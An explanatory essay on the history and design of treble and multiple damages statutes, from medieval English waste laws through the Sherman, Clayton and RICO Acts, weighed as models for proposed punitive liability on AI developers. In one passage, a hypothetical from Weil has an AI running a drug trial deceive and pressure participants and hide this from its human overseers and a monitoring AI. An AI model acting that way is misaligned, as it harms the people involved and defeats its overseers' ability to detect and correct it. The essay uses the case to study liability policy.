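# Treble and Multiple Damages Statutes as Models for AI Punitive Multipliers

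## What is a damages multiplier, and why has one been proposed for AI?

A damages multiplier is a statutory rule under which a court multiplies the loss a plaintiff has proved, usually by two or three, to set what the defendant must pay. Congress and state legislatures have put such rules into American antitrust, racketeering, government fraud, trademark, patent and consumer law. Since 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for a related approach to AI. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done vastly more, he argues, its developer should pay for the larger danger as well. He does not propose a fixed multiplier, but a legislature acting on his idea would face many of the drafting questions that legislators have already had to answer in the older statutes.

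### What each kind of award adds

The ordinary remedy in a civil suit is compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the plaintiff's proven losses, such as medical bills, lost wages or the value of a burned building, and often include a sum for pain. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter, and a jury usually sets the amount. A civil penalty is a fixed sum that the defendant owes for each violation of a statute, whether or not anyone lost money. A damages multiplier requires a proven loss, which the court multiplies by a number that the legislature set, or at least limited, before anyone sued.

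Suppose a company has caused a $1 million loss by violating a statute 50 times. The punitive award and penalty rate below are invented for illustration.

| Award | Calculation | Company pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensatory damages only | the proven loss | $1 million |
| Compensatory and punitive damages | $1 million + $4 million chosen by a jury | $5 million |
| Compensatory damages and a civil penalty | $1 million + (50 × $10,000) | $1.5 million |
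| Double damages | 2 × $1 million | $2 million |
| Treble damages | 3 × $1 million | $3 million |

The multiplied total includes the original loss, so treble damages add $2 million to the compensatory award here.

Statutes differ in how much choice they leave to the judge. An automatic multiplier applies once the plaintiff proves a violation and a resulting loss. Federal antitrust law generally works this way, so a judge must award treble damages even if they seem harsh. A discretionary multiplier only sets a ceiling. The Patent Act, for example, allows a judge to increase damages up to three times the amount found. A conditional multiplier applies if the plaintiff proves a further fact, often about what the defendant knew. A statute can combine these features. Under the Massachusetts consumer protection statute, a judge who finds a willful or knowing violation must at least double the damages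 and may go as high as treble.

### Losses larger than the company

All of these awards work by threatening a company with financial loss, but a company can lose no more than it has. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, defines an injurer as judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. Such a company has too little reason to spend money on prevention, because once a possible loss exceeds everything it owns, a larger loss would not increase what it has to pay.

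Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how wide the gap can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets risks causing a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent chance of the catastrophe, while a comprehensive program costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent chance. The comprehensive program therefore costs $190 million more and reduces the expected harm by $1.8 billion (0.9 percent of $200 billion), so it is well worth the money for society. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the comprehensive program reduces its own expected loss by just $45 million. If it considers only its own finances, it will choose the basic program.

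That arithmetic assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under that rule, the comprehensive program might persuade a jury to excuse the developer, saving it the whole $5 billion. How much this helps depends on whether courts can distinguish a program that leaves a 1 percent risk from one that leaves a 0.1 percent risk.

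Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes. He also notes that a company with few assets gets some precautions at a discount, because the money it spends on them might otherwise have gone to its victims. This discount matters less as accidents become less likely, so it gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

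Insurance can solve part of the problem, because an insurer that expects to pay claims will charge the company an annual premium that reflects the danger. But Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of private coverage, judging from the largest policies he could find. Single policies for airlines and nuclear operators are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. Writers on AI liability use the term "uninsurable risk" for a possible loss too large for any defendant or private insurer to pay. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible policy, and after a worse catastrophe there might be no working court in which to sue.

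Small AI companies can run short of money over much less. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the company was valued at $1 billion in 2023, and parents in several states had sued it over harm to their children. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported from the court papers that Character.AI's owner listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million and liabilities in the same range. The lawsuits were only part of the cause, since the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Still, the case shows that a startup's valuation can be a poor guide to what it could pay in damages.

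Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem with incentives in the AI industry. The conclusion surprised him, because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. By his analysis, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would easily survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, but several startups plausibly would not. His figures date from mid-2025, however, and the largest startups have grown a great deal since. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if they had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He thinks the race for market share distorts their choices more.

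The big companies would survive a $20 billion loss, but that is little evidence that they would survive a $1 trillion loss, which would exceed the net assets of any company Trout examined. His doubt about executives is harder to answer, because if the prospect of losing tens of billions barely affects their decisions, multiplied damages may not affect them much either.

### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposed punitive damages for AI because nobody can collect after an uninsurable catastrophe. These damages would "pull forward" the expected liability for a catastrophe into cases of harm small enough for the defendant to pay. Courts would award them after a near miss, an incident that did little or moderate harm but revealed a risk of catastrophe. The developer would owe the injured people compensation for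 their harm, plus a further sum for the uninsurable risk it had created.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives his standard example, in which an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system assigned to watch it. The drug injures the participants and they sue. Nobody at the company wanted the system to behave this way. Its faults happened to surface in a clinical trial, but the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident beforehand that its failure would be so small. A system with larger aims and more patience might have gone undetected until it could do far more harm.

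Weil supposes that the participants' losses come to $10 million and that the deployment also carried an uninsurable risk worth $2 billion in expected harm, which he would add as punitive damages. The total is 201 times the proven loss, whereas a treble damages statute allows three times. The award also depends on a jury's estimate of a harm that did not happen. Weil accepts that this estimate is a formidable problem, and that the scheme deters well only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

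The aim is to change what developers do before anyone is hurt. A company that expects to pay for the risks it takes whenever one of them causes a smaller accident has a reason to reduce those risks or delay a release. Weil would pair the punitive award with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. He presented the same package again in February 2026, in a talk that Harvard Law School announced as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). *Foom Liability*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on AI systems that suddenly improve themselves, also combines strict liability, extra punitive damages and required insurance. Hanson's version is closer to a true multiplier because it raises the award by a set factor for each of several warning signs, such as intentional deception, that contributed to the harm.

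### Why a statute

Judges built the law of punitive damages case by case, so in principle they could adapt it to AI. The main obstacle is the state of mind plaintiffs must prove. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a widely used summary of American tort law that Ramakrishnan quotes, reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, meaning an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others." Most states require malice, recklessness or something close to them. Weil thinks plaintiffs will seldom be able to prove this against an AI developer. In the clinical trial example, the company may have tested the system and sincerely believed it was safe enough.

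He also thinks the requirement fits badly with the goal of deterrence. Compensation falls short in these cases because nobody could collect for the catastrophe, whether the developer was reckless, careless or not at fault. He would therefore allow the extra award under ordinary negligence and strict liability.

Ramakrishnan believes that existing law reaches further than this suggests. Releasing a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk that it would behave dangerously might well justify punitive damages today, and he writes that a developer would invite them by arguing that it had no way to reduce the risk. Part of the gap that Weil describes would remain. A developer that never discovered the danger would still escape punitive damages, as would one that knew of it but persuaded the jury that it had acted responsibly. A jury that did punish a knowing release would have no established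 method for charging the company for a catastrophe that never occurred. Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), calls that use of punitive damages unprecedented and warns that it may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process.

Weil maintains that state courts have the power to make the change. Trout objects that the necessary shift in doctrine would affect all of tort law. A statute could avoid this because a legislature can confine a new rule to AI, and Weil says that either a state legislature or Congress could pass one. He prefers legislation because of timing. Liability affects developers' decisions only if they expect it, and courts can announce a rule only when a suitable case arrives, perhaps years after the decisions that mattered. A legislature could publish the rule before the first lawsuit. It could also require insurance and send part of each punitive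 award to an AI safety fund, both of which Weil's 2024 paper says need legislation. The due process question would remain, since a statute must also comply with the Constitution.

Existing multiplier statutes are useful here because they already authorize awards above compensation without the common law's test of malice. A plaintiff in an ordinary federal antitrust case, for instance, receives treble damages without having to show an evil motive. Courts have spent decades working out who may sue under these statutes, which losses count and who pays when several companies took part. The match with Weil's idea is imperfect because his award would be based on an estimated risk rather than a multiple of a proven loss. The statutes are therefore a better guide to drafting such a law than to deciding how large the award should be.

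### What the drafter has to choose

A legislature first chooses the trigger, which is what the plaintiff must prove before the multiplier applies. The trigger could be any harm from a covered AI system, harm plus recklessness, or harm plus proof that the incident was a near miss. A demanding trigger spares careful companies but makes trials longer and awards less certain.

The base, meaning the sum to which the multiplier applies, can matter as much as the multiplier's size. If a $1 million award consists of $600,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 for pain, trebling all of it produces $3 million. Trebling only the financial part produces a total of $2.2 million. A very alarming AI incident may injure nobody and leave no damages to multiply, so a statute meant to cover such incidents needs a civil penalty or a minimum award as well as a multiplier. The multiplier can be fixed,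 as in antitrust, or the statute can set a range or a ceiling within which the judge decides.

The statute must also specify who may sue and who must pay. The participants in Weil's clinical trial have an obvious claim, but a legislature might also allow suits by a state attorney general or by investors who lost money when the trial collapsed. The possible defendants are the developer that trained the model and the drug company that used it. If both contributed to the harm, someone has to decide whether each can owe the entire multiplied sum, and whether the one that pays can recover a share from the other.

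A legislature may also want to reward good conduct, such as by setting a lower multiple for a developer that tested its system thoroughly and reported the incident at once. As Ramakrishnan explains, records showing that a company knew about a risk can expose it to punitive damages, so the threat of liability may discourage companies from looking for risks. A discount for testing and disclosure would counter that effect, if the conditions are strict enough that a company cannot earn it with paperwork alone.

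## Why did legislatures begin to multiply damages?

English lawmakers were multiplying damages by the late thirteenth century, and American legislatures later did the same for timber, patents and business combinations. They seldom explained why they chose a particular multiple. For most of these statutes, the best evidence of purpose is the wrongs they covered and the other penalties they imposed.

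### Waste of land

The first Statute of Westminster (1275) allowed double and triple damages for certain wrongs. Taliadoros (2018), in *Thirteenth-Century Origins of Punitive or Exemplary Damages*, treats the statute as an important early source of punitive damages and examines its connection with Roman law. Under Roman law, an ordinary thief owed double the value of the goods, and a thief caught in the act owed four times their value.

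Three years later, Edward I applied treble damages to waste in the Statute of Gloucester (1278). Waste is lasting damage that a temporary holder does to land, such as felling its timber or pulling down a house. The rule covered widows and widowers who held a dead spouse's land for life, and other tenants for life or for a term of years. A tenant who committed waste forfeited the part of the land he had spoiled and paid three times the damage.

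A tenant with two years left could sell the trees and leave the next owner to wait decades for new ones. Compensation alone would have cost the tenant only the value of the timber, and only if the owner noticed the loss and could prove its size. Forfeiture on top of treble damages looks like punishment, but the extra money would also have compensated the owner for trees whose loss could not be proved.

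Later statutes made the remedy harder to escape. The second Statute of Westminster (1285) made clear that a tenant was liable without any warning. Many people had believed that a landowner could recover only for damage done after the tenant received a writ forbidding waste. In the fifteenth century Parliament also made tenants liable for the spoiled land and treble damages if they transferred their interest but went on taking the profits.

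Parliament also trebled damages for taking land by force. Under an act from the reign of William and Mary, a tenant who broke into a pound to recover goods that his landlord had seized for unpaid rent owed treble damages, but a landlord who seized goods when no rent was due owed only double. Parliament may have thought the tenant's wrong was worse, or it may simply have sympathized with landlords.

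### Monopolies

English monarchs granted favored subjects the exclusive right to make or sell particular goods. James I had declared in 1610 that such monopolies were against the law, according to the preamble to the Statute of Monopolies. Parliament passed that statute in 1624, though official editions date it to 1623. It declared monopolies void, with exceptions that included patents of up to 14 years for new inventions. People could recover treble damages and double the costs of the suit if a monopolist had obstructed their business or seized their goods.

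Parliament seems to have expected the defendants to be well connected. It barred them from delaying these suits with royal protections, injunctions and several other procedural devices. This bar and the double costs suggest that Parliament wanted merchants to sue and knew they would need help. Parliament has since repealed the treble damages clause, but the exception for inventions survives.

### Timber and patents in America

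American legislatures extended liability for treble damages from tenants to strangers who crossed a boundary and cut someone else's trees. If a trespasser owed only the market price, he could in effect buy timber the owner had never agreed to sell. In remote woodland, the owner might also never learn who took it. Many of these timber trespass statutes lower the award for someone who honestly mistook the boundary, so punishment was probably a large part of their purpose.

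American judges treated multiplied damages as an exception that a plaintiff had to claim in the proper form. In *Chipman v. Emeric*, a California case of the 1850s, a trial court had trebled a jury's award for waste. Justice Heydenfeldt reversed the judgment because the plaintiff had not expressly demanded treble damages under the statute. He took this rule from Bacon's Abridgment, an English legal reference work.

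Congress adopted treble damages for patents less directly. Under the Patent Act of 1790, a jury assessed the inventor's damages and the infringer also forfeited property to the inventor. The Patent Act of 1793 replaced the jury's assessment with a formula that required an infringer to pay at least three times the price at which the inventor usually sold or licensed the invention.

The base was therefore a price, so an inventor who normally licensed a machine for $50 could collect at least $150 from an infringer without proving any loss. That made sense because a usual price is much easier to prove than the sales an inventor would otherwise have made. It was less helpful to an inventor who had never sold or licensed anything. In 1800 Congress kept the multiple but changed the base to the inventor's actual damages.

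Trebling remained mandatory until 1836, when Congress made treble damages the maximum and gave judges the discretion they still have. In *Seymour v. McCormick* (1853), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the old rule had trebled damages for infringers who acted in ignorance or good faith as well as for those who were "wanton and malicious." The new discretion to treble was meant for the second group. By then the multiplier in patent law was mainly a punishment, whatever its purpose had been in 1793.

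The Court also found that the trial judge had misdescribed the base damages. McCormick's 1847 patent covered improvements to his reaper, chiefly a convenient seat for the worker who raked the grain, but the judge had told the jury that the infringer owed as much as if he had copied the whole machine. Trebling the award would also have trebled any excess that this instruction caused.

### How the Sherman Act came to treble damages

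By the late 1880s, companies in many industries had formed trusts, which put competitors under common control. Senator John Sherman of Ohio proposed to outlaw combinations that restricted competition or raised prices, and to let their victims sue. His 1888 bill, the U.S. Senate's *A Bill To declare unlawful trusts and combinations in restraint of trade*, let buyers recover the full price they had paid for any goods that a combination had made more expensive, but it contained no multiplier.

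Sherman introduced the same remedy again in December 1889. On January 14, 1890, the Finance Committee struck it out of the new bill and substituted twice the damages, plus the costs of the suit. The amendment of March 18 added a reasonable attorney's fee and allowed suits over any amount, however small. Suppose a buyer had paid $100 for sugar, including a $10 overcharge:

| Version | What the buyer recovers | Amount before costs and fees |
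| --- | --- | --- |
| 1888 and December 1889 | the full price | $100 |
| January 14, 1890 | double damages and costs | $20 |
| March 18, 1890 | double damages, costs and attorney's fee | $20 |
| Act of July 2, 1890 | treble damages, costs and attorney's fee | $30 |

The earliest version, a refund of the whole price, was often the harshest, because it exceeds treble damages whenever the overcharge is less than a third of the price. It would also have spared the buyer from having to prove what sugar would have cost without the combination, which is hard to do. But a combination that raised the price by $1 would have owed as much on a $100 sale as one that raised it by $30. Double damages made the award proportional to the harm, but required the buyer to prove the size of the overcharge.

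Senator James George of Mississippi thought that almost nobody would use the remedy. In a speech of February 27, printed in the Congressional Record, he argued that the injured parties were consumers, because dealers passed the higher prices on to them, and that each consumer's loss would be tiny. He imagined a farmer in Missouri, Texas or Kansas who had lost $25 on sugar. To win $50, the farmer would have to sue a rich corporation in a distant city, hire lawyers, find reluctant witnesses and pay their expenses. George predicted that "few, if any, of such suits will ever be instituted," and that none would succeed.

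On March 21, according to the Congressional Record, Sherman called the measure of damages "a matter of detail" for Congress to settle, but said he thought it should be "commensurate with the difficulty" of bringing a private suit against such a combination. This is the clearest reason anyone gave for the extra money while the bill was in Sherman's hands. He did not explain how difficult he thought a suit would be, or why double damages would match the difficulty.

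Sherman was more definite that harm should trigger the civil remedy, whatever the company had intended. In January his committee had limited the bill to combinations intended to suppress competition or raise prices. George objected that a plaintiff could never prove this, and the March version again covered combinations that merely tended to have those effects. Sherman told the Senate that nobody could prove a corporation's intention, and that requiring such proof would defeat the law. He regarded intent as a question for the criminal punishment of individuals.

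The March 25 version of the bill still provided for double damages. Soon afterwards the Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, which six days later returned a complete rewrite that provided for treble damages. The rewritten bill passed the Senate 52 to 1 and the House 242 to 0 after very little debate (*Sherman Antitrust Act 26 Stat. 209 (1890)*). The House Judiciary Committee's *Protection of Trade and Commerce Against Unlawful Restraints and Monopolies* (1890) described the treble damages clause without justifying the number. The committee admitted that no member would have written quite this bill, and recommended it as perhaps the only one that could pass.

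Congress enacted the remedy as section 7. Anyone "injured in his business or property" by a violation could recover "three fold the damages by him sustained," with costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The fee addressed part of George's objection, since a farmer who won would no longer have to pay his lawyer out of $50 or $75. But he would still have to sue where the defendant lived or could be found, and pay his own legal expenses if he lost.

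Congress re-enacted the treble-damages remedy in nearly the same words in section 4 of the Clayton Act (1914) and extended it to violations of the other antitrust laws. Plaintiffs still sue under section 4. Congress repealed the original provision, section 7 of the Sherman Act, in 1955, according to the editorial notes in the U.S. Code.

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed both sets of debates in *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). It concluded that the Congress of 1890 saw the suit mainly as a remedy for individuals, especially consumers, and trebled the damages partly to punish and partly to offset the difficulty that Sherman described. In 1914, members of the House first presented private suits as a way for injured people to obtain justice, and only later in the debate did the bill's sponsors also stress their value in enforcing the law. Sherman clearly understood that victims needed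 a reason to sue, but it is an overstatement to say that Congress designed treble damages from the start to recruit private enforcers.

### Was three ever calculated?

None of these documents contains a calculation that leads to three. The number probably came from English law, which had used treble damages for six centuries, including against monopolies. American judges still consulted English books about such damages. This evidence is circumstantial, and it does not explain why the Judiciary Committee preferred three to Sherman's two. Double damages also had a long history, and Congress had chosen them as recently as 1863 for fraud against the government.

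To calculate the multiple, lawmakers would have had to decide what the extra money was for. If they wanted to punish, the multiple should have risen with the defendant's guilt, as it could in patent cases after 1836. A fixed multiple that applies regardless of intent, as in the Sherman Act, is poorly suited to punishment.

If legislatures wanted to pay people to enforce the law, the right multiple would depend on the cost of a suit relative to the plaintiff's loss. Suppose George's farmer had lost $25 and would spend $200 on travel and missed work that he could not recover even if he won. He would need eight times his damages just to cover those expenses, so raising the multiple from two to three would not make suing worthwhile. A merchant who had lost $10,000 and faced the same expenses could sue profitably for single damages. For small claims, recovering the attorney's fee probably mattered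 more than the multiplier.

A multiplier meant to compensate for losses that are hard to prove would be different again, because it would depend on how much of the loss usually cannot be proved. Treble damages exactly compensate a landowner who can prove only a third of the timber that a trespasser took. If he can prove all of it, he receives three times his loss.

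## How does automatic trebling work in antitrust and racketeering cases?

Private antitrust plaintiffs sue under section 4 of the Clayton Act. In 1970 Congress copied the central words of that section into the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a statute aimed at organized crime. Both laws treble damages automatically, but they cover different violations. RICO's list of offenses is so broad that plaintiffs soon used it mainly in disputes between ordinary businesses.

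### What a plaintiff must prove under section 4

The current law, the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), allows "any person" to sue, including companies. Foreign governments can usually recover only their actual damages, plus costs and attorney's fees. A foreign state can recover triple damages only if it mainly does commercial business, gives up the special defenses of a government and was not buying on a government's behalf. A foreign health ministry that overpaid a vaccine cartel would therefore recover only its actual damages, plus costs and fees.

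The plaintiff must have been "injured in his business or property." Overcharges and lost profits qualify, but physical injuries such as a broken leg do not. The injury must also have occurred "by reason of" something the antitrust laws forbid. Courts have relied on that phrase to reject claims from many people whom a violation harmed only indirectly.

A plaintiff who proves all this "shall recover threefold the damages by him sustained," and the word "shall" removes the judge's discretion. The defendant also pays the costs of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee, but a defendant who wins still pays its own lawyers. A separate section of the Clayton Act gives plaintiffs four years to sue.

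### A price-fixing case from start to finish

Suppose three manufacturers secretly agree to raise the price of an industrial adhesive from $10 to $12 a unit. A furniture company buys one million units from them at the higher price before the agreement collapses.

The company must prove that the manufacturers agreed to fix the price. Identical prices are not enough, because competitors often charge the same price after watching each other. The company will therefore look for emails or a conspirator willing to testify. Once it proves the agreement, the manufacturers cannot defend themselves by showing that $12 was reasonable.

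It must also prove the overcharge, which is the difference between what it paid and what it would have paid without the agreement. Nobody ever charged that second price, so economists have to estimate it, and any error in their estimate is tripled in the award. They may compare prices before, during and after the conspiracy, or look at a similar market outside the conspirators' control, and then adjust for changes in costs and demand. Suppose the manufacturers show that a rise in the cost of resin would have pushed the price to $10.50 anyway. The overcharge then falls to $1.50 a unit, and the trebled award falls from $6 million to $4.5 million.

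Courts do not require exact proof of the amount of damages. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court held that juries may not guess but may make a reasonable estimate from the available evidence, because otherwise a wrongdoer could escape liability by making the harm hard to measure.

If the jury accepts the $2 overcharge, the judgment builds up as follows. The attorney's fee is invented.

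| Item | Who decides | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single damages | jury | 1 million × $2 = $2 million |
| Treble damages, including the original loss | judge | 3 × $2 million = $6 million |
| Attorney's fee, not trebled | judge | $1.5 million |
| Prejudgment interest | judge | usually nothing |
| Total | | $7.5 million |

In 1980, Congress added a limited provision for prejudgment interest. The judge may award simple interest on the actual damages, from service of the complaint until judgment, if that would be just. In deciding this, the judge may consider only whether either side acted in bad faith, broke rules against delay, or acted mainly to prolong the case or make it more expensive. At 5 percent over four years, interest on the $2 million would be $400,000. A plaintiff whose opponents defend the case honestly and promptly should expect none. The provision does not cover the years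 between the overcharge and the complaint, which may be many if the conspiracy was well hidden. Part of the trebled award therefore makes up for interest the plaintiff never receives.

Jurors usually do not know that the judge will treble their damages figure. Federal appeals courts have generally barred anyone from telling them, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Pollock & Riley v. Pearl Brewing* (1974). Courts worry that jurors who knew would try to prevent a windfall. A jury that thought $2 million was the right total might report damages of about $667,000, which trebling would only bring back to $2 million. Some jurors might reject a valid claim altogether. The drawback of the rule is that jurors decide close cases without knowing how severe the result will be.

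The furniture company's task is much easier if the Justice Department has already won a case against the same manufacturers. Under section 5 of the Clayton Act, a final judgment for the government is prima facie evidence of the violation in a private suit, so the jury may find a violation based on that judgment alone unless the manufacturers rebut it. Courts can go further and stop a defendant from reopening an issue that it fully contested and lost. Section 5 also suspends the four-year limit while the government's case is pending and for a year afterwards.

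This removes much of the difficulty Senator George described in 1890, when he imagined a farmer searching for reluctant witnesses in a distant city. The company must still prove its own purchases and the overcharge. Defendants can avoid creating the evidence by accepting a consent judgment before any witness testifies, which gives them a reason to settle early with the government.

### How the remedy reached RICO

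In the late 1960s, senators worried that criminal gangs were taking over legitimate companies and using threats and illegal cash to drive out honest competitors. In 1967, Senator Roman Hruska of Nebraska proposed amending the Sherman Act to address the problem. The American Bar Association (ABA) preferred a separate statute, partly because antitrust precedents on who may sue would have made it harder for victims of organized crime to bring claims.

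The bill that became RICO passed the Senate 73 to 1 without a private claim for damages. Representative Sam Steiger of Arizona then asked the House Judiciary Committee to add one resembling the antitrust remedy, and the ABA recommended section 4 of the Clayton Act as the model. The committee agreed, and its report described the change in one sentence. Three members objected that a malicious competitor could ruin an innocent business by suing over the winnings from two games of poker. The full House rejected a proposal to give treble damages to victims of malicious RICO suits. The Senate accepted the House version without a conference.

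The resulting clause, now section 1964(c) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, follows the Clayton Act almost word for word. A person "injured in his business or property" recovers treble damages, costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The important change is that Congress required the injury to result from "a violation of section 1962" instead of from anything forbidden by the antitrust laws.

Section 1962 makes it illegal to invest in, take over or run an enterprise through a "pattern of racketeering activity." Racketeering activity means any crime on a long list that includes murder, arson, bribery and drug dealing, but also mail fraud and wire fraud. A pattern requires at least two such acts, the last within ten years of an earlier one. Mail and wire fraud consist of using letters, telephones or other communications to carry out a scheme to defraud, and nearly all business frauds involve at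 least one of these. Before 1970, the victim of such a scheme normally had to sue for fraud under state law.

### *Sedima* and the everyday fraud case

The clause was tested in a commercial dispute that did not involve organized crime. Sedima, a Belgian company, had a joint venture with an American company, Imrex, to supply electronic parts to a Belgian buyer. Imrex filled about $8 million in orders. Sedima came to believe that Imrex was cheating it of at least $175,000 by inflating its bills. It sued for breach of contract and several other ordinary wrongs, and added RICO claims based on mail and wire fraud. Trebling would have turned the $175,000 into $525,000, plus attorney's fees.

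The trial court dismissed the RICO claims, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal because Imrex had no criminal conviction and Sedima had not suffered a "racketeering injury," meaning some harm beyond the fraud itself. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Sedima, S. P. R. L. v. Imrex Co* (1985), rejected both requirements by five votes to four. Justice Byron White wrote that RICO covers acts for which a defendant could be convicted, whether or not anyone has prosecuted. He saw no basis in the text for requiring a separate racketeering injury, since racketeering consists of committing the listed crimes and a plaintiff harmed by those crimes has therefore been harmed by racketeering.

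White acknowledged that Congress had not foreseen the result. He cited an ABA task force that had found 270 trial court decisions in civil RICO cases before 1985. Of these, 3 percent dated from the 1970s and 43 percent from 1984 alone. The plaintiff alleged securities fraud in 40 percent of the cases and ordinary fraud in a business setting in another 37 percent. Nine percent involved the kinds of crime usually associated with professional criminals. The figures exclude suits that settled before any ruling, but the gap between the fraud cases and the professional-crime cases is too wide for settlements to explain.

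### Was the breadth a mistake?

The majority had good reasons to be wary of requiring a conviction. Prosecutors often charge only a fraction of what a defendant did, so many victims would have no conviction that covered their loss. Defendants would try to escape civil suits by negotiating guilty pleas to offenses outside RICO's list. Plaintiffs would also have to wait for criminal trials to end. They could sue only where the government had already acted, although one purpose of treble damages is to encourage private suits where prosecutors have done nothing.

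White also denied that suits against respectable companies showed misuse. Congress had meant to reach legitimate businesses that commit crimes, and it had told courts to read RICO liberally. It had also passed the clause despite hearing warnings about its breadth. White's argument has some merit, because a company that loses $175,000 to fraudulent invoices suffers the same loss whether or not the sender is connected to the Mafia.

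Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that private plaintiffs would not use RICO with the restraint expected of prosecutors. Federal prosecutors had instructions to use the statute sparingly and to leave most private frauds to the state courts, and Congress had written a broad list of crimes expecting this restraint. A private plaintiff has the opposite incentive, because adding a RICO claim to a fraud suit triples the possible award and adds attorney's fees. Marshall thought that a defendant facing so much liability, and the label "racketeer," would often settle a claim with no merit.

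The objection about who chooses the cases is convincing, and it applies to any statute that lets private plaintiffs collect multiplied damages for offenses written for prosecutors. The claim about settlements is harder to assess. The ABA task force also reported that plaintiffs were using RICO for extortion, but we can't tell from a count of court decisions how many defendants paid to end bad claims.

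Marshall's solution shows how hard it is to narrow such a remedy after the fact. He would have limited RICO to losses distinct from the listed crimes, such as the profits a business lost when a racketeer drove it from the market. If a racketeer burned down a shop to frighten its owner into paying protection money, the owner could recover the payments under RICO but would have to sue under state law for the building. White called this "topsy-turvy" because it favored indirect victims over direct ones.

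Justice Lewis Powell, who also dissented, thought courts could read the word "pattern" to mean ongoing criminal activity. White agreed that the failure to define the word was part of the problem, along with the inclusion of mail, wire and securities fraud. Four years later, in *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell*, the Court held that a pattern requires related crimes that continue over time or threaten to continue. This definition excludes some one-off disputes, but a long-running billing fraud can still qualify.

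### A remedy without a time limit

Congress copied the Clayton Act's treble-damages remedy into RICO but left out the time limit for suing. For 17 years, courts borrowed time limits from state law, so the deadline varied by state and sometimes by the crime alleged. The ABA task force described the results as "confused, inconsistent, and unpredictable."

The U.S. Supreme Court settled which time limit applies to civil RICO suits in *Agency Holding Corp. v. Malley-Duff & Associates, Inc.* (1987). Crown Life, an insurance company, had dismissed its Pittsburgh agent, Malley-Duff, in February 1978 for missing a sales quota. Malley-Duff claimed that the company had set an impossible quota to take over a lucrative territory. Malley-Duff filed an antitrust suit that April and a RICO suit in March 1981. The trial judge dismissed the RICO suit under Pennsylvania's two-year limit for fraud, and the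 appeals court revived it under the state's six-year general limit.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor applied the Clayton Act's four-year limit, so the agent had sued in time. She reasoned that the Clayton Act and RICO both use the "carrot of treble damages" to encourage private plaintiffs to deal with a national problem that public prosecutors lack the resources to handle. RICO cases also often cross state lines, so using state limits would have led to disputes over which state's limit applied. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the suit could proceed but objected to borrowing the Clayton Act's limit. He argued that if no state limit was suitable, RICO had none, and only Congress could add one.

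Borrowing settled the length of the period but left other questions open. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rotella v. Wood* held that the four years do not wait for a plaintiff to discover the pattern of racketeering as well as the injury. In *Tafflin v. Levitt* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to carry over the rule that only federal courts hear Clayton Act claims. The two remedies now compare as follows:

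| | Clayton Act, section 4 | Civil RICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of loss | business or property | business or property |
| Trigger | any violation of the antitrust laws | a violation of section 1962 |
| Award | treble damages, costs and fee | treble damages, costs and fee |
| Prejudgment interest | limited provision since 1980 | no provision in the clause |
| Time limit | four years, set by Congress | four years, borrowed by the Supreme Court |
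| Courts | federal only | federal or state |

### The exclusion of securities fraud

White had written in *Sedima* that any correction must come from Congress. Ten years later, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 over a presidential veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Litigation Reform*. The act removed most securities fraud from civil RICO. Marshall had complained that RICO let investors bypass decades of securities law, under which they could recover their losses but ordinarily not attorney's fees. Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made a similar argument in testimony quoted in *Senate Report 104-98*. He said that securities law already gave investors adequate remedies, so it was unfair to threaten defendants with treble damages as well.

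Congress drafted the exclusion to be hard to evade. A plaintiff may not rely on "any conduct that would have been actionable as fraud" in buying or selling securities, so an investor cannot seek treble damages by calling a misleading stock offering mail fraud. If Congress had only deleted securities fraud from the list of crimes, investors could still have done this.

Under *18 USC 1964*, the exclusion does not protect a defendant who is criminally convicted in connection with the fraud, and the time limit then starts when the conviction becomes final. So for securities fraud, Congress adopted something close to the conviction requirement that the Court had rejected ten years earlier. White's objections to that requirement apply here too, because investors who want treble damages now depend on prosecutors, and a defendant has a reason to bargain for a plea to some unrelated offense.

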